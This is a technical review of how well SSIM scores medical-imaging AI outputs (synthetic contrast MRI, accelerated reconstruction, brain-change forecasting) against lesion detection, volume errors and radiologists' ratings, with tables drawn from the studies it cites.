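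*Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images* (Gkotsis, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports both SSIM and tumour errors for current models. The team used three models to generate T1C scans from T1, T2 and FLAIR for 335 glioma patients. The first, CoNeS, computes each pixel from its position and the input scans. The second was a diffusion model, and the third was a diffusion model that also received the CoNeS output. The team computed SSIM on a slice through the tumour. They also trained a separate program to outline the tumour for each kind of image, and gave each program the three scans without contrast as well.

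| T1C image given to the outlining program | SSIM | PSNR in enhancing tumour (dB) | Dice for enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.434 |
| CoNeS | 0.949 | 17.5 | 0.675 |
| Diffusion | 0.955 | 17.9 | 0.487 |
| CoNeS and diffusion | 0.957 | 20.0 | 0.739 |
| Real scan | – | – | 0.745 |

SSIM ranked the best model first but put the other two in the wrong order. The diffusion model scored 0.005 higher than CoNeS, yet its images were little better than having no T1C image at all for segmenting the enhancing tumour, which contrast is given to show. For the tumour core, which also includes dead and non-enhancing tissue, Dice followed the same order as SSIM.

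A generated T1C scan is computed from the other three scans, so it gave the outlining program no new measurements. Some of the differences in Dice scores may therefore reflect how easily the program learned from each kind of image, as well as how accurate the images were.

The individual cases are more worrying. The diffusion model drew a bright ring, a typical sign of a high-grade tumour, around a low-grade one. In another patient, all three models almost entirely missed a small lesion at the back of the brain. A third patient had already had surgery, and a small bright spot beside the cavity suggested that the tumour was growing back. All three models reproduced the cavity and the swelling around it but left out the spot, which would have determined the patient's treatment.

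Medical physicists, not radiologists, assessed these cases, and they knew which images were generated. The SSIM scores are averages over all patients, so these particular scans may have scored differently. GE HealthCare employees wrote this study, and Bayer employees wrote the Dohmen papers. Both companies sell gadolinium contrast agents, so they have a commercial interest in doubts about a substitute. But both groups used public scans, so others can check the results.

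*Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI* reports similar cases for a GAN that generates contrast-enhanced images. In some patients the GAN added bright regions that the real scan did not contain, and in others it brightened only part of the tumour. It also filled in what was probably dead tissue at the centre of one tumour, because that feature was not clearly visible in the scan without contrast.

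The scans a model receives can affect what it leaves out. *Impact of non-contrast-enhanced imaging input sequences* generated eleven versions of the same contrast-enhanced breast scan from different combinations of inputs. One 63-year-old patient's 16 mm cancer did not brighten in any version made without diffusion-weighted images, which show how freely water moves through tissue.

### Lesions in accelerated scans

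False anatomy also occurs in reconstruction, even though the model has new measurements of the patient. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams reconstructed brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the measurements. The organisers used SSIM to choose the leading entries and sent only those to radiologists, who ranked them by how well they showed disease. According to *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020), some of the images with high SSIM scores contained hallucinations. The organisers were most concerned about false structures that look normal. If a network draws a normal fold of cortex over an abnormal one, it adds false anatomy and removes a sign of disease in the same error.

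Noordman and colleagues write that the best entries reached an SSIM of about 95%, and that disease could be hiding in the "final dissimilar 5%". The risk is real, but the 5% figure is misleading because an SSIM of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of the image is correct.

*End-to-End AI-based MRI Reconstruction and Lesion Detection Pipeline* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared SSIM directly with lesion detection, using knee scans with tears of the meniscus, the cartilage pad in the joint. The tear positions came from *fastMRI+*, a set of labels that one specialist radiologist drew on 1,172 knee scans. Zhao and colleagues trained a program to find tears in fully sampled images, then ran it on reconstructions of 37 other patients' scans. U-Net and VarNet are two reconstruction networks.

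| Images searched | Tears found, out of 205 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 145 | 77 |
| U-Net, 4 times faster | 69 | 51 |
| VarNet, 4 times faster | 88 | 82 |
| VarNet, 8 times faster | 75 | 70 |
| VarNet, 4 times faster, program retrained on VarNet images | 137 | 57 |

At an acceleration factor of 4, SSIM did not differ significantly between slices where the program found the tear and slices where it missed it. Noordman and colleagues describe this as a comparison of images with and without lesions, but all of these slices had a tear. That makes the result more useful, because it means a slice's SSIM did not indicate whether the program would find the tear.

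It is less clear that the tears had disappeared. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the networks partly or completely lost them, and they show an example. But after retraining on VarNet images, the program found 137 tears, nearly as many as in the full scans and with fewer false alarms. Retraining should not have recovered so many if most of the missing tears had been erased. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the retrained program overfitted and marked places where a tear had been lost. A simpler explanation is that VarNet changed the texture of the images and the original program had not been trained on it. A radiologist might have done better or worse than either version.

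The 2026 paper *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* copied details from one brain scan into another, choosing details that would barely change the incomplete measurements. The combined brains looked realistic, but a U-Net reconstruction did not show the added details. A new lesion can change the measurements too little for a network to use, and the network then fills in whatever is usual at that position.

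### Realistic errors planted on purpose

HalluGen (Kim, 2025) is a diffusion model that adds believable but false anatomy to an image. The user chooses the type, position and severity of each error, which makes the method a compromise between crude artificial damage and the uncontrolled mistakes of real models. On MRI from low-field scanners, which are cheaper but produce poorer images, the added errors reduced the intersection over union of outlined structures (their shared area divided by their combined area) from 0.86 to 0.36. This corresponds to a drop in Dice score from 0.92 to 0.53.

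Kim then used the images to test existing metrics and to develop a new one, which compares features from a neural network and gives more weight to the regions that differ most. It was more sensitive to the planted errors than traditional metrics. These errors look like something a model would produce, which partly answers the objection to artificial distortions. But they all come from one diffusion model, and a metric tuned to them could miss other errors.

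Some evidence also favours SSIM when it is computed around the lesion. *Exploiting Completeness Perception with Diffusion Transformer for Unified 3D MRI Synthesis* (2026) presents CoPeDiT, a model that generates missing types of brain MRI. The researchers computed SSIM within the tumour regions and also ran a segmentation program, trained only on real scans, on the completed sets of images. CoPeDiT had the best average on both tests, whether one type of scan was missing or three.

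SSIM in the tumour could replace outlining, with less effort, if the two scores always agreed, but one model leading on both is little evidence of how they rank the others. In the study by Gkotsis and colleagues, the diffusion model still scored higher than CoNeS when PSNR was restricted to the enhancing tumour, even though CoNeS images gave far better outlines.

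## Predicting a future scan, and the score for copying the last one

Most of a brain looks the same from one visit to the next, so a copy of the patient's last scan (the no-change baseline) can get a high SSIM without predicting any change. A model's SSIM is therefore hard to interpret unless the copy's SSIM is reported too.

Weather forecasters have the same problem, because "tomorrow will be like today" is often right. They report how much of that simple forecast's error a better forecast removes. The equivalent for SSIM is

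$$\text{skill} = \frac{\mathrm{SSIM}_{\text{model}} - \mathrm{SSIM}_{\text{copy}}}{1 - \mathrm{SSIM}_{\text{copy}}}$$

A skill of 1 means a perfect prediction, 0 means the model did no better than the copy, and a negative value means it did worse. If the copy scores 0.92 and the model 0.93, the skill is 0.01/0.08 = 0.125. The model has closed one eighth of the gap between the copy's score and a perfect score, although an SSIM of 0.93 sounds excellent on its own.

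### Published scores for the copy

Published SSIM values for copying the last scan are hard to find. *Time Series Generative Learning with Application to Brain Imaging Analysis* (2024) at least defines such a baseline, using the first scan as the prediction for people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking less severe than dementia. *Temporal Flow Matching for Learning Spatio-Temporal Trajectories in 4D Longitudinal Medical Imaging* (2025) reports the copy's SSIM on three public datasets. Its model, Temporal Flow Matching, learns the difference between earlier images and the next one, so it can return the last image unchanged where it predicts no difference.

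| Images | SSIM of the copy | SSIM of the model | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart MRI | 0.933 | 0.945 | 0.18 |
| CT of blood flow after a stroke | 0.956 | 0.976 | 0.45 |
| Glioma MRI | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.04 |

The glioma task is the only one that uses scans from separate visits, and it has the lowest skill. The heart images show different moments of the heartbeat, and the CT images show contrast agent passing through the brain. The glioma gain of 0.004 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.012 across three training runs, and the test set had only 14 images.

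The same glioma predictions did better on squared error, which was roughly a third lower for the model than for the copied last scan. This may be because the model corrected differences in overall brightness between visits, which have little effect on SSIM.

The other models in the comparison came from video prediction and generated the whole image from scratch. On the glioma scans, one of them scored 0.079 and another −0.025, both far worse than copying the last scan. The researchers blame the small training set of 48 cases and the large differences between patients.

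### Choosing a fair copy

The raw copy is too weak a baseline in one respect, because its scanner noise differs from the noise in the second scan. In flat tissue with noise of 1% of the data range, the copy has an SSIM of 0.82 with the real follow-up, while a perfectly smooth image has 0.90. Removing noise alone therefore gives a skill of 0.45. Researchers should also score a lightly smoothed copy and use whichever copy scores higher as the baseline.

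An unaltered copy of the last scan is too hard a baseline for some models. Many newer models use an autoencoder, a network that compresses the scan into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt scan loses detail, so such a model could predict the disease's progression correctly and still score below the copy. Passing the last scan through the same autoencoder gives a baseline with the same loss of detail, so any improvement over it comes from the prediction.

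A model cannot reach an SSIM of 1, because even two scans from the same day differ in noise and head position. If repeat scans had an SSIM of 0.95, a model that scored 0.93 when copying the last scan scored 0.92 would have achieved a third of the possible improvement over copying.

A model can also gain skill from scanner changes. If follow-up scans tend to come from a newer machine, the model can learn what that machine's images look like and score higher than a copy of the last scan without predicting any disease progression. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's skill on pairs of scans from the same scanner with its skill on pairs from different scanners.

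Poor registration between visits lowers the SSIM of both the copied scan and the model's prediction. But warping the follow-up scan until every structure matches the earlier one shrinks enlarged ventricles back to their old size, which erases the change the model was supposed to predict. Alignment that only shifts and rotates the scan preserves that change.

Stable patients and patients who get worse need separate scores, because averaging over both groups can hide where the skill comes from. Suppose 80 patients are stable and the copy scores 0.95 for them, while 20 get worse and the copy scores 0.85. A model that scores 0.96 for the stable patients and 0.85 for the others has an overall skill of 0.11, although it did no better than the copy for the patients who got worse.

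### Models for Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, a structure needed for memory, and enlarges the lateral ventricles, the largest fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Researchers can measure these volumes in both the predicted scan and the real follow-up. They can then check whether the model with the best SSIM also has the smallest volume error.

*Brain Latent Progression* (Puglisi, Alexander and Ravì, 2025) used 11,730 scans from 2,805 people in three long-term studies: ADNI in North America, AIBL in Australia and OASIS-3. First and follow-up visits were 4.3 years apart on average. Its diffusion model, BrLP, also receives the person's age, sex and diagnosis, along with a separate forecast of how large certain brain regions will be. The paper compared BrLP with CounterSynth, a GAN that warps the existing scan.

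*Multimodal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion Models for Spatiotemporal Brain MRI Forecasting* (Scardace, Ingala and colleagues, 2026) extends BrLP with genetic data and estimates of future dementia severity and tau, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. The new model, MC-LDM, was tested on 664 visits by 197 people in ADNI, and one of the people shown in the paper was followed for 14 years. *ProgFormer* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model on ADNI, AIBL and OASIS, with varying intervals between scans. The sequential version finishes the coarse image before refining it, while the interleaved version alternates between building the coarse image and refining it.

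The table shows predictions from a single earlier scan. Volume errors are comparable only within a row.

| Study and test data | Models | SSIM | Volume error | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puglisi and colleagues, people with Alzheimer's disease | BrLP / CounterSynth | 0.910 / 0.838 | Hippocampus: 0.031 / 0.024 | No |
| Scardace and colleagues, ADNI | MC-LDM / BrLP | 0.924 / 0.915 | Ventricles: 0.291 / 0.407 | Yes |
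| Ding and colleagues, ADNI | Sequential / interleaved | 0.936 / 0.943 | Several regions: 0.234 / 0.230 | Yes |
| Ding and colleagues, AIBL | Sequential / interleaved | 0.939 / 0.924 | Several regions: 0.245 / 0.223 | No |
| Ding and colleagues, OASIS | Sequential / interleaved | 0.942 / 0.931 | Several regions: 0.303 / 0.281 | No |

SSIM and volume error disagree in three of the five rows. The two ProgFormer versions differ little compared with the variation between scans, so their rows are weak evidence in either direction. The BrLP row is more informative. Puglisi and colleagues suspect that BrLP underestimates progression and that CounterSynth overestimates ageing. If so, CounterSynth would be more accurate in patients whose hippocampus is shrinking fast and less accurate elsewhere. In healthy people its hippocampal error was indeed twice BrLP's, and in the Alzheimer's patients its error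 for the thalamus, a relay centre deep in the brain, was more than four times as large.

Even when the same model has the best SSIM and the lowest volume error, SSIM can make a large improvement look trivial. MC-LDM cut the error in ventricle volume by 28.5% compared with BrLP, but raised SSIM by only 0.009.

Puglisi and colleagues also ran BrLP on Alzheimer's patients with the diagnosis set to cognitively normal. With one input scan, the wrong diagnosis raised the hippocampal error from 0.031% to 0.035% of brain volume, a statistically significant increase. SSIM was 0.907 with either diagnosis.

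The comparison tables in these three papers have no row for the copy, so readers cannot calculate the skill. They cannot use the copy's score from another paper either, because a single model's SSIM varies too much between studies. TADM-3D, a diffusion model that predicts changes in intensity, has an SSIM on ADNI of 0.573 in the paper by Scardace and colleagues and 0.927 in the one by Ding and colleagues. In the Scardace paper, TADM-3D's ventricle error (0.417) was almost the same as BrLP's (0.407), although BrLP's SSIM was 0.915. TADM-3D's squared error was also very large, which suggests a mismatch in intensity scale more than wrong anatomy.

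Volume predictions also need a simple baseline. Puglisi and colleagues used BrLP to pick the people whose hippocampus would shrink fastest over two years, because a drug trial can measure an effect sooner in them. Selecting people with BrLP identified 20% more of these fast decliners than random selection did. Using an ordinary regression that predicted the volume directly, without generating a scan, identified 26% more. On data from another study, the gains over random selection were 19% with the regression and 15% with BrLP.

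### Glioma and multiple sclerosis

Glioma growth is harder to forecast than gradual shrinkage because treatment can stop or reverse it. Treatment-aware diffusion (TaDiff) therefore takes earlier scans, the treatment and the time interval as inputs, and generates the future scan and the tumour's growth. *3D-GlioPREDICT* (2026) points out that TaDiff needs several earlier scans, so it is less suited to planning treatment for a new patient.

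*Rectified flow-based prediction of post-treatment brain MRI from pre-radiotherapy priors* (2026) measures local growth and shrinkage as well as SSIM. A registration program warps the scan from before radiotherapy onto the real follow-up and then onto the predicted one. The warp shows how much the tissue expanded or contracted at each point. A copy of the earlier scan would show no change in volume anywhere, so it could not score well where the brain had changed. The researchers excluded scans taken after one test patient had a later operation, because the model could not predict surgery.

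In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres, and new lesions can appear between visits. A copy of the last scan contains none of these new lesions, so a stronger simple baseline is an atlas showing how often lesions occur at each position in other patients. In *FORESEE-MS*, Akhavan Aghdam, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested whether deep learning models could improve on such an atlas using a patient's FLAIR scan. No model reliably beat the atlas when the researchers pooled the scores for all voxels. The cohort was small, so the result doesn't settle whether FLAIR scans contain useful information about where an individual's next lesion will form.

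*Spatio-Temporal Conditional Diffusion Models for Forecasting Future Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Masks* (Favero, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids measuring whole-scan similarity by predicting only the outlines of new and growing lesions. The study used 2,131 MRI scans from clinical trials, covering six treatments, and judged the outlines partly by the number and location of lesions. Healthy tissue outside the outlines does not affect the lesion count. *Physics-Grounded Disentangled Flow Modeling for Brain Disease Progression Trajectory* (2026) presents a model that generates a whole scan, and reports agreement in the lesion region separately from SSIM and PSNR.

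### Scoring the change instead of the scan

Subtracting the last scan from the real follow-up gives a map of the true change, and subtracting it from the predicted scan gives a map of the predicted change. Comparing the two maps leaves out the anatomy that stayed the same.

Squared error is the same for the scans and the change maps, because the last scan cancels out. SSIM is not, because it divides the error by the variation within each window. Take tissue with a standard deviation of 0.10 in which disease causes a change with a standard deviation of 0.01, and let the model predict no change. The local SSIM of the scan, with equal means and L = 1, is

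$$1 - \frac{0.0001}{0.0201 + 0.0009} = 0.995$$

The change map removes the tissue's own variation from the denominator, and SSIM falls to 0.90. That is still far too high for a prediction that missed the entire change, because C2 is too large for such small values. If L is set to 0.1, closer to the actual range of the changes, SSIM falls to 0.08. The choice of L therefore matters even more for change maps than for scans. Change maps also contain negative values wherever the tissue became darker, which can distort the luminance term.

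Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Progression as Latent Drift*, computed SSIM both ways for eight models on 1,140 pairs of scans from ADNI and AIBL. They also used a separate program to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from each predicted scan. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | SSIM of the scan | SSIM of the change map | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.961 | 0.771 | 79.4% |
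| Latent Drift | 0.948 | 0.820 | 88.3% |
| BrLP | 0.857 | 0.806 | 82.8% |
| Palette | 0.809 | 0.803 | 82.9% |

CycleGAN had the best scan SSIM of the eight models but only the sixth-best change map. Across the models, the rank correlation with diagnostic accuracy is 0.48 for scan SSIM and 0.90 for change-map SSIM. The difference is in the expected direction, but eight models is a small sample, and the diagnosis may depend partly on shrinkage already visible in the earlier scan.

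Feng and colleagues call the underlying failure "identity collapse". Over a year, the disease may account for less than 1% of the variation in a scan, so a network that learns to generate the whole future scan reduces its training error mainly by reproducing the old one. Their model instead predicts the difference between compressed versions of the two scans and rounds small differences to zero, so that noise does not count as change. They also checked for copying by tracking how similar each model's predictions remained to the first scan over four years. A prediction shows too little change if it resembles the first scan more closely than the real follow-up does.

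Correlation is another way to compare the two change maps. In *Forecasting Future Anatomies*, Farki, Moradi and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network to predict maps of grey matter two years ahead, each on a larger and a smaller data set. On ADNI, all ten versions had an SSIM between 0.986 and 0.990, while the correlation between predicted and true change ranged from 0.10 to 0.25. Two versions with the same SSIM of 0.987 had correlations of 0.100 and 0.253, the latter being the highest of the ten. The SSIM values are high partly because the researchers aligned the maps to a standard brain, smoothed them and reduced their resolution.

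A later model from the same group predicts changes over 2 to 10 years. In *Covariate-Conditioned One-Step Diffusion for Multi-Horizon 3D Brain MRI Prediction*, Shiferaw, Farki and colleagues (2026) found that SSIM and the correlation moved in opposite directions as the interval grew.

| Test data and interval | SSIM | Correlation with the true change |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI, 2 years | 0.982 | 0.444 |
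| ADNI, 3 years | 0.980 | 0.464 |
| ADNI, 6 years | 0.976 | 0.512 |
| ADNI, 10 years | 0.975 | 0.582 |
| AIBL, 3 years | 0.985 | 0.444 |

The brain changes more over a longer interval, which lowers SSIM but makes the pattern of change easier to distinguish from noise. The two three-year rows suggest that the patient mix has a similar effect. AIBL has the higher SSIM and the lower correlation, and 79% of its participants were cognitively normal, compared with 40% in ADNI. A high SSIM is easier to get in a mostly healthy group because their brains change little.

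Correlation ignores the size of the change, so a model that predicts half the true shrinkage everywhere gets a perfect 1. It is undefined for a copy of the last scan, because the predicted change is zero at every voxel. Noise also limits how high the correlation can go. If noise and registration errors contribute as much variance to the true change map as the disease does, even a perfect forecast of the disease reaches only 0.71. A correlation of 0.25 may therefore be poor or close to the limit, and repeat scans of the same people would help show which.

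Feng and colleagues checked the size of the predicted change in three brain regions by dividing it by the true change. For their model, the ratio was between 0.93 and 1.18. *BrainPath* (2025) uses a second network to estimate how many years separate two scans. Its estimate for the input and predicted scans should match the intended interval. A copy of the input would fail this test, but a model could pass it by ageing every brain at the average rate.

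### What SSIM rewards when the future is uncertain

A single predicted scan has to commit to one outcome even when the input cannot determine it. Suppose a new lesion has a 20% chance of appearing at a certain position in flat tissue. In the window there, the lesion would have a variance v of 0.0004, and the mean would be the same with or without it. C2 is 0.0009. The model can draw the lesion at any fraction a of its true contrast, from 0 (omitted) to 1 (fully drawn). With p for the chance of a lesion, the expected local SSIM is

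$$E(a) = p\,\frac{2av + C_2}{(1 + a^2)v + C_2} + (1 - p)\,\frac{C_2}{a^2 v + C_2}$$

| Contrast drawn | SSIM if the lesion appears | SSIM if it does not | Expected SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.692 | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| 15% | 0.779 | 0.990 | 0.948 |
| 50% | 0.929 | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.692 | 0.754 |

The best choice is to draw the lesion at about 15% of its contrast. The patient will have either a full lesion or none, so this prediction matches neither outcome. A radiologist could mistake the drawn lesion for a faint early one or overlook it.

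Squared error also favours a ghost, with a best contrast that always equals the probability, here 20%. SSIM behaves differently for conspicuous lesions. If the lesion's standard deviation is 0.10 instead of 0.02, the best contrast for a 20% chance is only 2%, too faint to see. It is still only about 10% at a 50% chance, but jumps to roughly 80% once the chance rises slightly above one half. Maximising SSIM is therefore close to taking a majority vote, and a model that does so will leave out nearly every conspicuous lesion that has less than a 50% chance of appearing.

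The same calculation applies when a lesion is certain to appear but its position is uncertain. If five positions are equally likely, each has a 20% chance, and the best image shows a faint lesion at each one. If a ventricle wall may move by one, two or three millimetres, the best image shows a blurred edge.

### SSIM as a training objective

Some developers train reconstruction networks on SSIM, usually by minimising 1 − SSIM. Suppose a prediction network is trained the same way on many patients whose first scans look alike, and one in five of them develops a lesion. If nothing in the input shows which patients will develop it, the network gets the lowest average loss by drawing a faint ghost of the lesion for all of them. Training on more patients of the same kind would only bring the network closer to this optimum. It needs information that distinguishes the patients, such as a blood test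 or an additional type of scan.

If SSIM were also the test metric, the ghost would raise the score, as smoothing does in reconstruction, even though the network has not predicted which patients would get the lesion.

Models with other training objectives can produce a similar compromise. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so each run can give a different future. Scardace and colleagues average eight runs in compressed form and turn the average into one scan, and Puglisi and colleagues average 64. Puglisi and colleagues also measured separately how much averaging and the forecast of regional volumes added to the basic model.

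| Version of BrLP | SSIM | Hippocampal error | Ventricle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.892 | 0.029 | 0.349 |
| With averaging | 0.907 | 0.029 | 0.307 |
| With volume forecast | 0.901 | 0.021 | 0.259 |
| With both | 0.914 | 0.020 | 0.231 |

Averaging raised SSIM more than the volume forecast did, but it reduced the ventricle error less and left the hippocampal error unchanged. Averaging is a reasonable way to estimate a gradual quantity such as ventricle size, because the average of several plausible values is also plausible. But averaging a brain with a lesion and a brain without one produces an implausible image.

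### Keeping several futures

The alternative is to keep the individual runs. In the example, a well-calibrated model would draw the full lesion in 20% of its runs and leave it out of the rest. A doctor could then see both outcomes and how likely each is. *Temporal Flow Matching for Learning Spatio-Temporal Trajectories in 4D Longitudinal Medical Imaging* proposes adding random sampling to its model for this purpose, as an aid to risk assessment and planning.

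SSIM penalises this approach. A single run from the calibrated model has an expected local SSIM of 0.902, compared with 0.938 for a model that never draws the lesion and 0.948 for the ghost. Scoring only the best of many runs does not solve the problem, because it favours models that produce wildly different futures, one of which may match.

A better test checks whether the forecast probabilities match the outcomes. Among patients for whom 20% of the runs contain a lesion, about one in five should develop it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. If the true risk is 20%, the expected score is 0.16 for a forecast of 20% and 0.20 for a forecast of no risk, so the correct forecast scores better.

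Puglisi and colleagues found that the spread between runs grew with the length of the forecast, and that predictions with a larger spread tended to have a lower SSIM. Users can therefore treat a large spread as a sign that a prediction may be unreliable, even before the real follow-up scan exists.

### Checking identity and anatomy

A defender of SSIM can reply that a predicted scan must first show the right person's brain with its normal structures in place, and that SSIM tests this well. There is good evidence that it does. *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures* (2026) used SSIM to match ADNI scans from the same person and made no errors among people with normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia, despite scanner changes and long intervals between scans.

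SSIM also detects models that fail badly. The video model that scored below zero on glioma scans produced visibly noisy images. When Ding and colleagues removed the part of their network that lays out the whole brain, SSIM on ADNI fell from 0.936 to 0.003.

But SSIM can identify a person after years of dementia only because the disease changes the score less than the differences between people do. Passing this identity check is therefore little evidence that a model predicted the disease. Some models hardly need the check. The model by Shiferaw and colleagues adds its predicted change to the patient's last map, so it starts with the right anatomy and would lose it only if the predicted change were badly wrong.

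## How well SSIM agrees with radiologists

Several groups have compared SSIM with radiologists' ratings of damaged or reconstructed images. Some found close agreement, but one found that SSIM never matched the ratings better than root mean squared error, the kind of score it was meant to improve on.

### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

The best evidence for SSIM comes from the 2020 fastMRI challenge. Two of its tracks were for scans 4 and 8 times faster. The third, called Transfer, used a quarter of the measurements and tested teams on scanners from manufacturers whose machines had supplied no training data. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* reports that six radiologists viewed six cases from each track, reconstructed by the three teams with the highest SSIM. They could compare each image with the full scan but did not know which team had made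 it. They ranked the teams by how well the images showed the disease, with 1 as the best rank.

| Track | Team | Mean SSIM | Mean rank from radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times faster | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 |
| | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 |
| | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 |
| 8 times faster | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 |
| | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 |
| | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 |
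| | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 |
| | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 |

The submission with the highest mean SSIM also ranked first with the radiologists in all three tracks. In 16 of the 18 cases, the image with the highest SSIM also got the best rating. The SSIM and radiologist rankings differ only in the order of ATB and Neurospin in two tracks, where their mean SSIM differed by 0.001 and 0.002. Some mismatch there is unsurprising, since each mean SSIM is based on more than 250 scans and each radiologist ranking on only six.

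The radiologists also disagreed most with one another in the tracks where the SSIM scores were close. Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which is 0 when judges show no agreement and 1 when they all give the same order, was 0.46 and 0.39 in the first two tracks. It was 0.78 in the Transfer track, where SSIM separated the teams more widely. This is a good result for SSIM, because failing to separate images is hardly a flaw in a metric when experts can't agree on them either.

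I would still not treat the 16 out of 18 as results from independent tests, because AIRS Medical had the best model by a clear margin, and any score that ranked that model first would have got most of the cases right. PSNR and normalised squared error were similarly related to the ratings, so the result supports reference metrics in general more than SSIM in particular.

The radiologists also saw only images already selected by SSIM score, so an entry with clear lesions but a low SSIM would never have reached them. All five finalist teams had trained their networks with a loss based on SSIM or on a mixture that included its multi-scale version. One team lost about 0.3 in SSIM because its model made the air around the head almost black, while the reference scans had noise there. Masking the background would not have lifted that team into the final, but it would have put another team, ATB,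 among the Transfer finalists.

SSIM can rank images in the same order as radiologists without showing whether any are good enough for clinical use. Several radiologists commented that none of the images in the Transfer track or at 8 times acceleration would be acceptable in practice, although the winning entries had SSIMs of 0.940 and 0.952, respectively. The hallucinations described earlier also occurred in images from these finalists.

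### Compressed scans and moving heads

Hospitals compress scans to save storage, and they need to know how much they can compress them before image quality suffers. In *The quest for "diagnostically lossless" medical image compression*, Kowalik-Urbaniak, Brunet and colleagues (2014) tested whether SSIM could be used to set that limit. The team, which included Zhou Wang, one of SSIM's inventors, compressed ten CT slices by two methods at five levels each. Two radiologists judged every image twice beside the original and had to reject any with noticeable distortion.

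The results are areas under the curve (AUC), which here means the chance that a randomly chosen accepted image scores better than a randomly chosen rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Images judged | SSIM | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All whole slices | 0.947 | 0.890 |
| Whole brain slices | 0.945 | 0.852 |
| Whole body slices | 0.939 | 0.923 |
| Small patches of brain | 0.718 | 0.648 |
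| Small patches of the body | 0.842 | 0.854 |

For whole slices, SSIM clearly agreed with the radiologists better than squared error did. On 100 held-out judgements, an SSIM threshold of about 0.95 failed all 16 cases that the radiologists had rejected, but also 27 of the 84 they had accepted. The equivalent threshold for squared error did almost as well, passing 1 of the 16 and failing 29 of the 84.

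SSIM's advantage was less consistent for patches 35 pixels wide, which are closer in size to a lesion. Kowalik-Urbaniak and colleagues attribute the poor result on brain patches to the radiologists accepting nearly every patch, which left little to predict. That doesn't explain the result on body patches, where squared error performed slightly better than SSIM.

They also used a modified version of SSIM. They dropped the luminance term, because compression barely changes local brightness, and removed the background and skull before scoring. The AUC was highest when the remaining constant was close to zero. These figures can't be assumed to hold for whole-image SSIM with the standard constants.

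The same caution applies to *Structural similarity index family for image quality assessment in radiological images* (Prieto Renieblas, Turrero Nogués and colleagues, 2017). The researchers blurred MRI scans and plain X-rays, added noise and other distortions, and had radiologists judge the results against the originals. They then compared these judgements with 16 metrics from the SSIM family, eight of them new, and recommended four as good substitutes for a radiologist. These four take account of which edges are preserved and which change, and the approach also covers texture and several simulated viewing distances. Ordinary SSIM does none of this explicitly, so the study supports modifying SSIM more than using it unchanged.

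*Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (Marchetto, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2024) provides a more realistic test by using real head movement. Twenty-two healthy volunteers in Copenhagen and nine in Cardiff moved their heads on purpose during scans, and a scan of the same person lying still served as the reference. Two neuroradiologists and two radiographers scored the Copenhagen scans from 1 (useless for diagnosis) to 5 (no artefacts), and one of the neuroradiologists scored the Cardiff scans.

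SSIM and the other four reference metrics, including PSNR, correlated strongly with the scores for all four types of MRI in the Copenhagen data. *Evaluating the match of image quality metrics with radiological assessment*, an earlier paper by Eichhorn, Chemnitz-Thomsen and colleagues, found SSIM and PSNR to be the best of seven metrics. But both studies used the same 22 volunteers, so they don't independently confirm each other.

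Image preparation strongly affected the correlations. They were strongest when Marchetto and colleagues scored only the brain and normalised the intensities by percentiles. They dropped sharply without a brain mask, because background filled more than 60% of the image. Masking also strengthened the correlations in the angiography study by Akasaka and colleagues. Marchetto's team found nearly the same correlations whether they averaged over slices or took the worst slice, although the readers had based their scores on the worst one.

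The volunteers all had healthy brains, so the readers could not judge whether movement hid signs of disease. They judged blur, noise and artefacts, which SSIM is well suited to assessing.

### Ten metrics and five radiologists

Pambrun and Noumeir (2015) also studied compressed CT, but judged SSIM less favourably in *Limitations of the SSIM quality metric in the context of diagnostic imaging*. Using simulated scans, they demonstrated four weaknesses that follow from the formula: SSIM weights all regions equally, underestimates damage near hard edges, is unstable where the image is nearly flat, and is insensitive where the image is bright. They also showed how these weaknesses affect a program that uses SSIM to limit compression. For the same loss of SSIM, such a program can discard more detail beside a bone than in soft tissue, even if a radiologist needs to see the tissue beside the bone.

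The main evidence against SSIM from human readers comes from *Comparison of objective image quality metrics with expert radiologists' opinion* (Mason et al., 2020), a study of degraded MRI images. Mason and colleagues added noise, blur, undersampling, motion and wavelet compression at several strengths to nine brain and nine abdominal images to produce a set of 414. Two neuroradiologists scored the brain images and three abdominal radiologists scored the abdominal images, giving 1,017 overall quality scores.

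SSIM had a lower rank correlation with the radiologists' pooled scores than six of the other nine metrics, including visual information fidelity (VIF) and the feature similarity index (FSIM). It did not have a higher correlation than root mean squared error in any comparison, or fit the scores significantly better. This contradicts the usual reason for reporting SSIM beside PSNR, which is that SSIM is closer to an expert's view.

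VIF estimates how much of the information in the reference a viewer could still extract from the altered image. FSIM compares edges and other distinct features. It also averages its local scores differently from SSIM:

$$\mathrm{FSIM} = \frac{\sum_x S(x)\,P(x)}{\sum_x P(x)}$$

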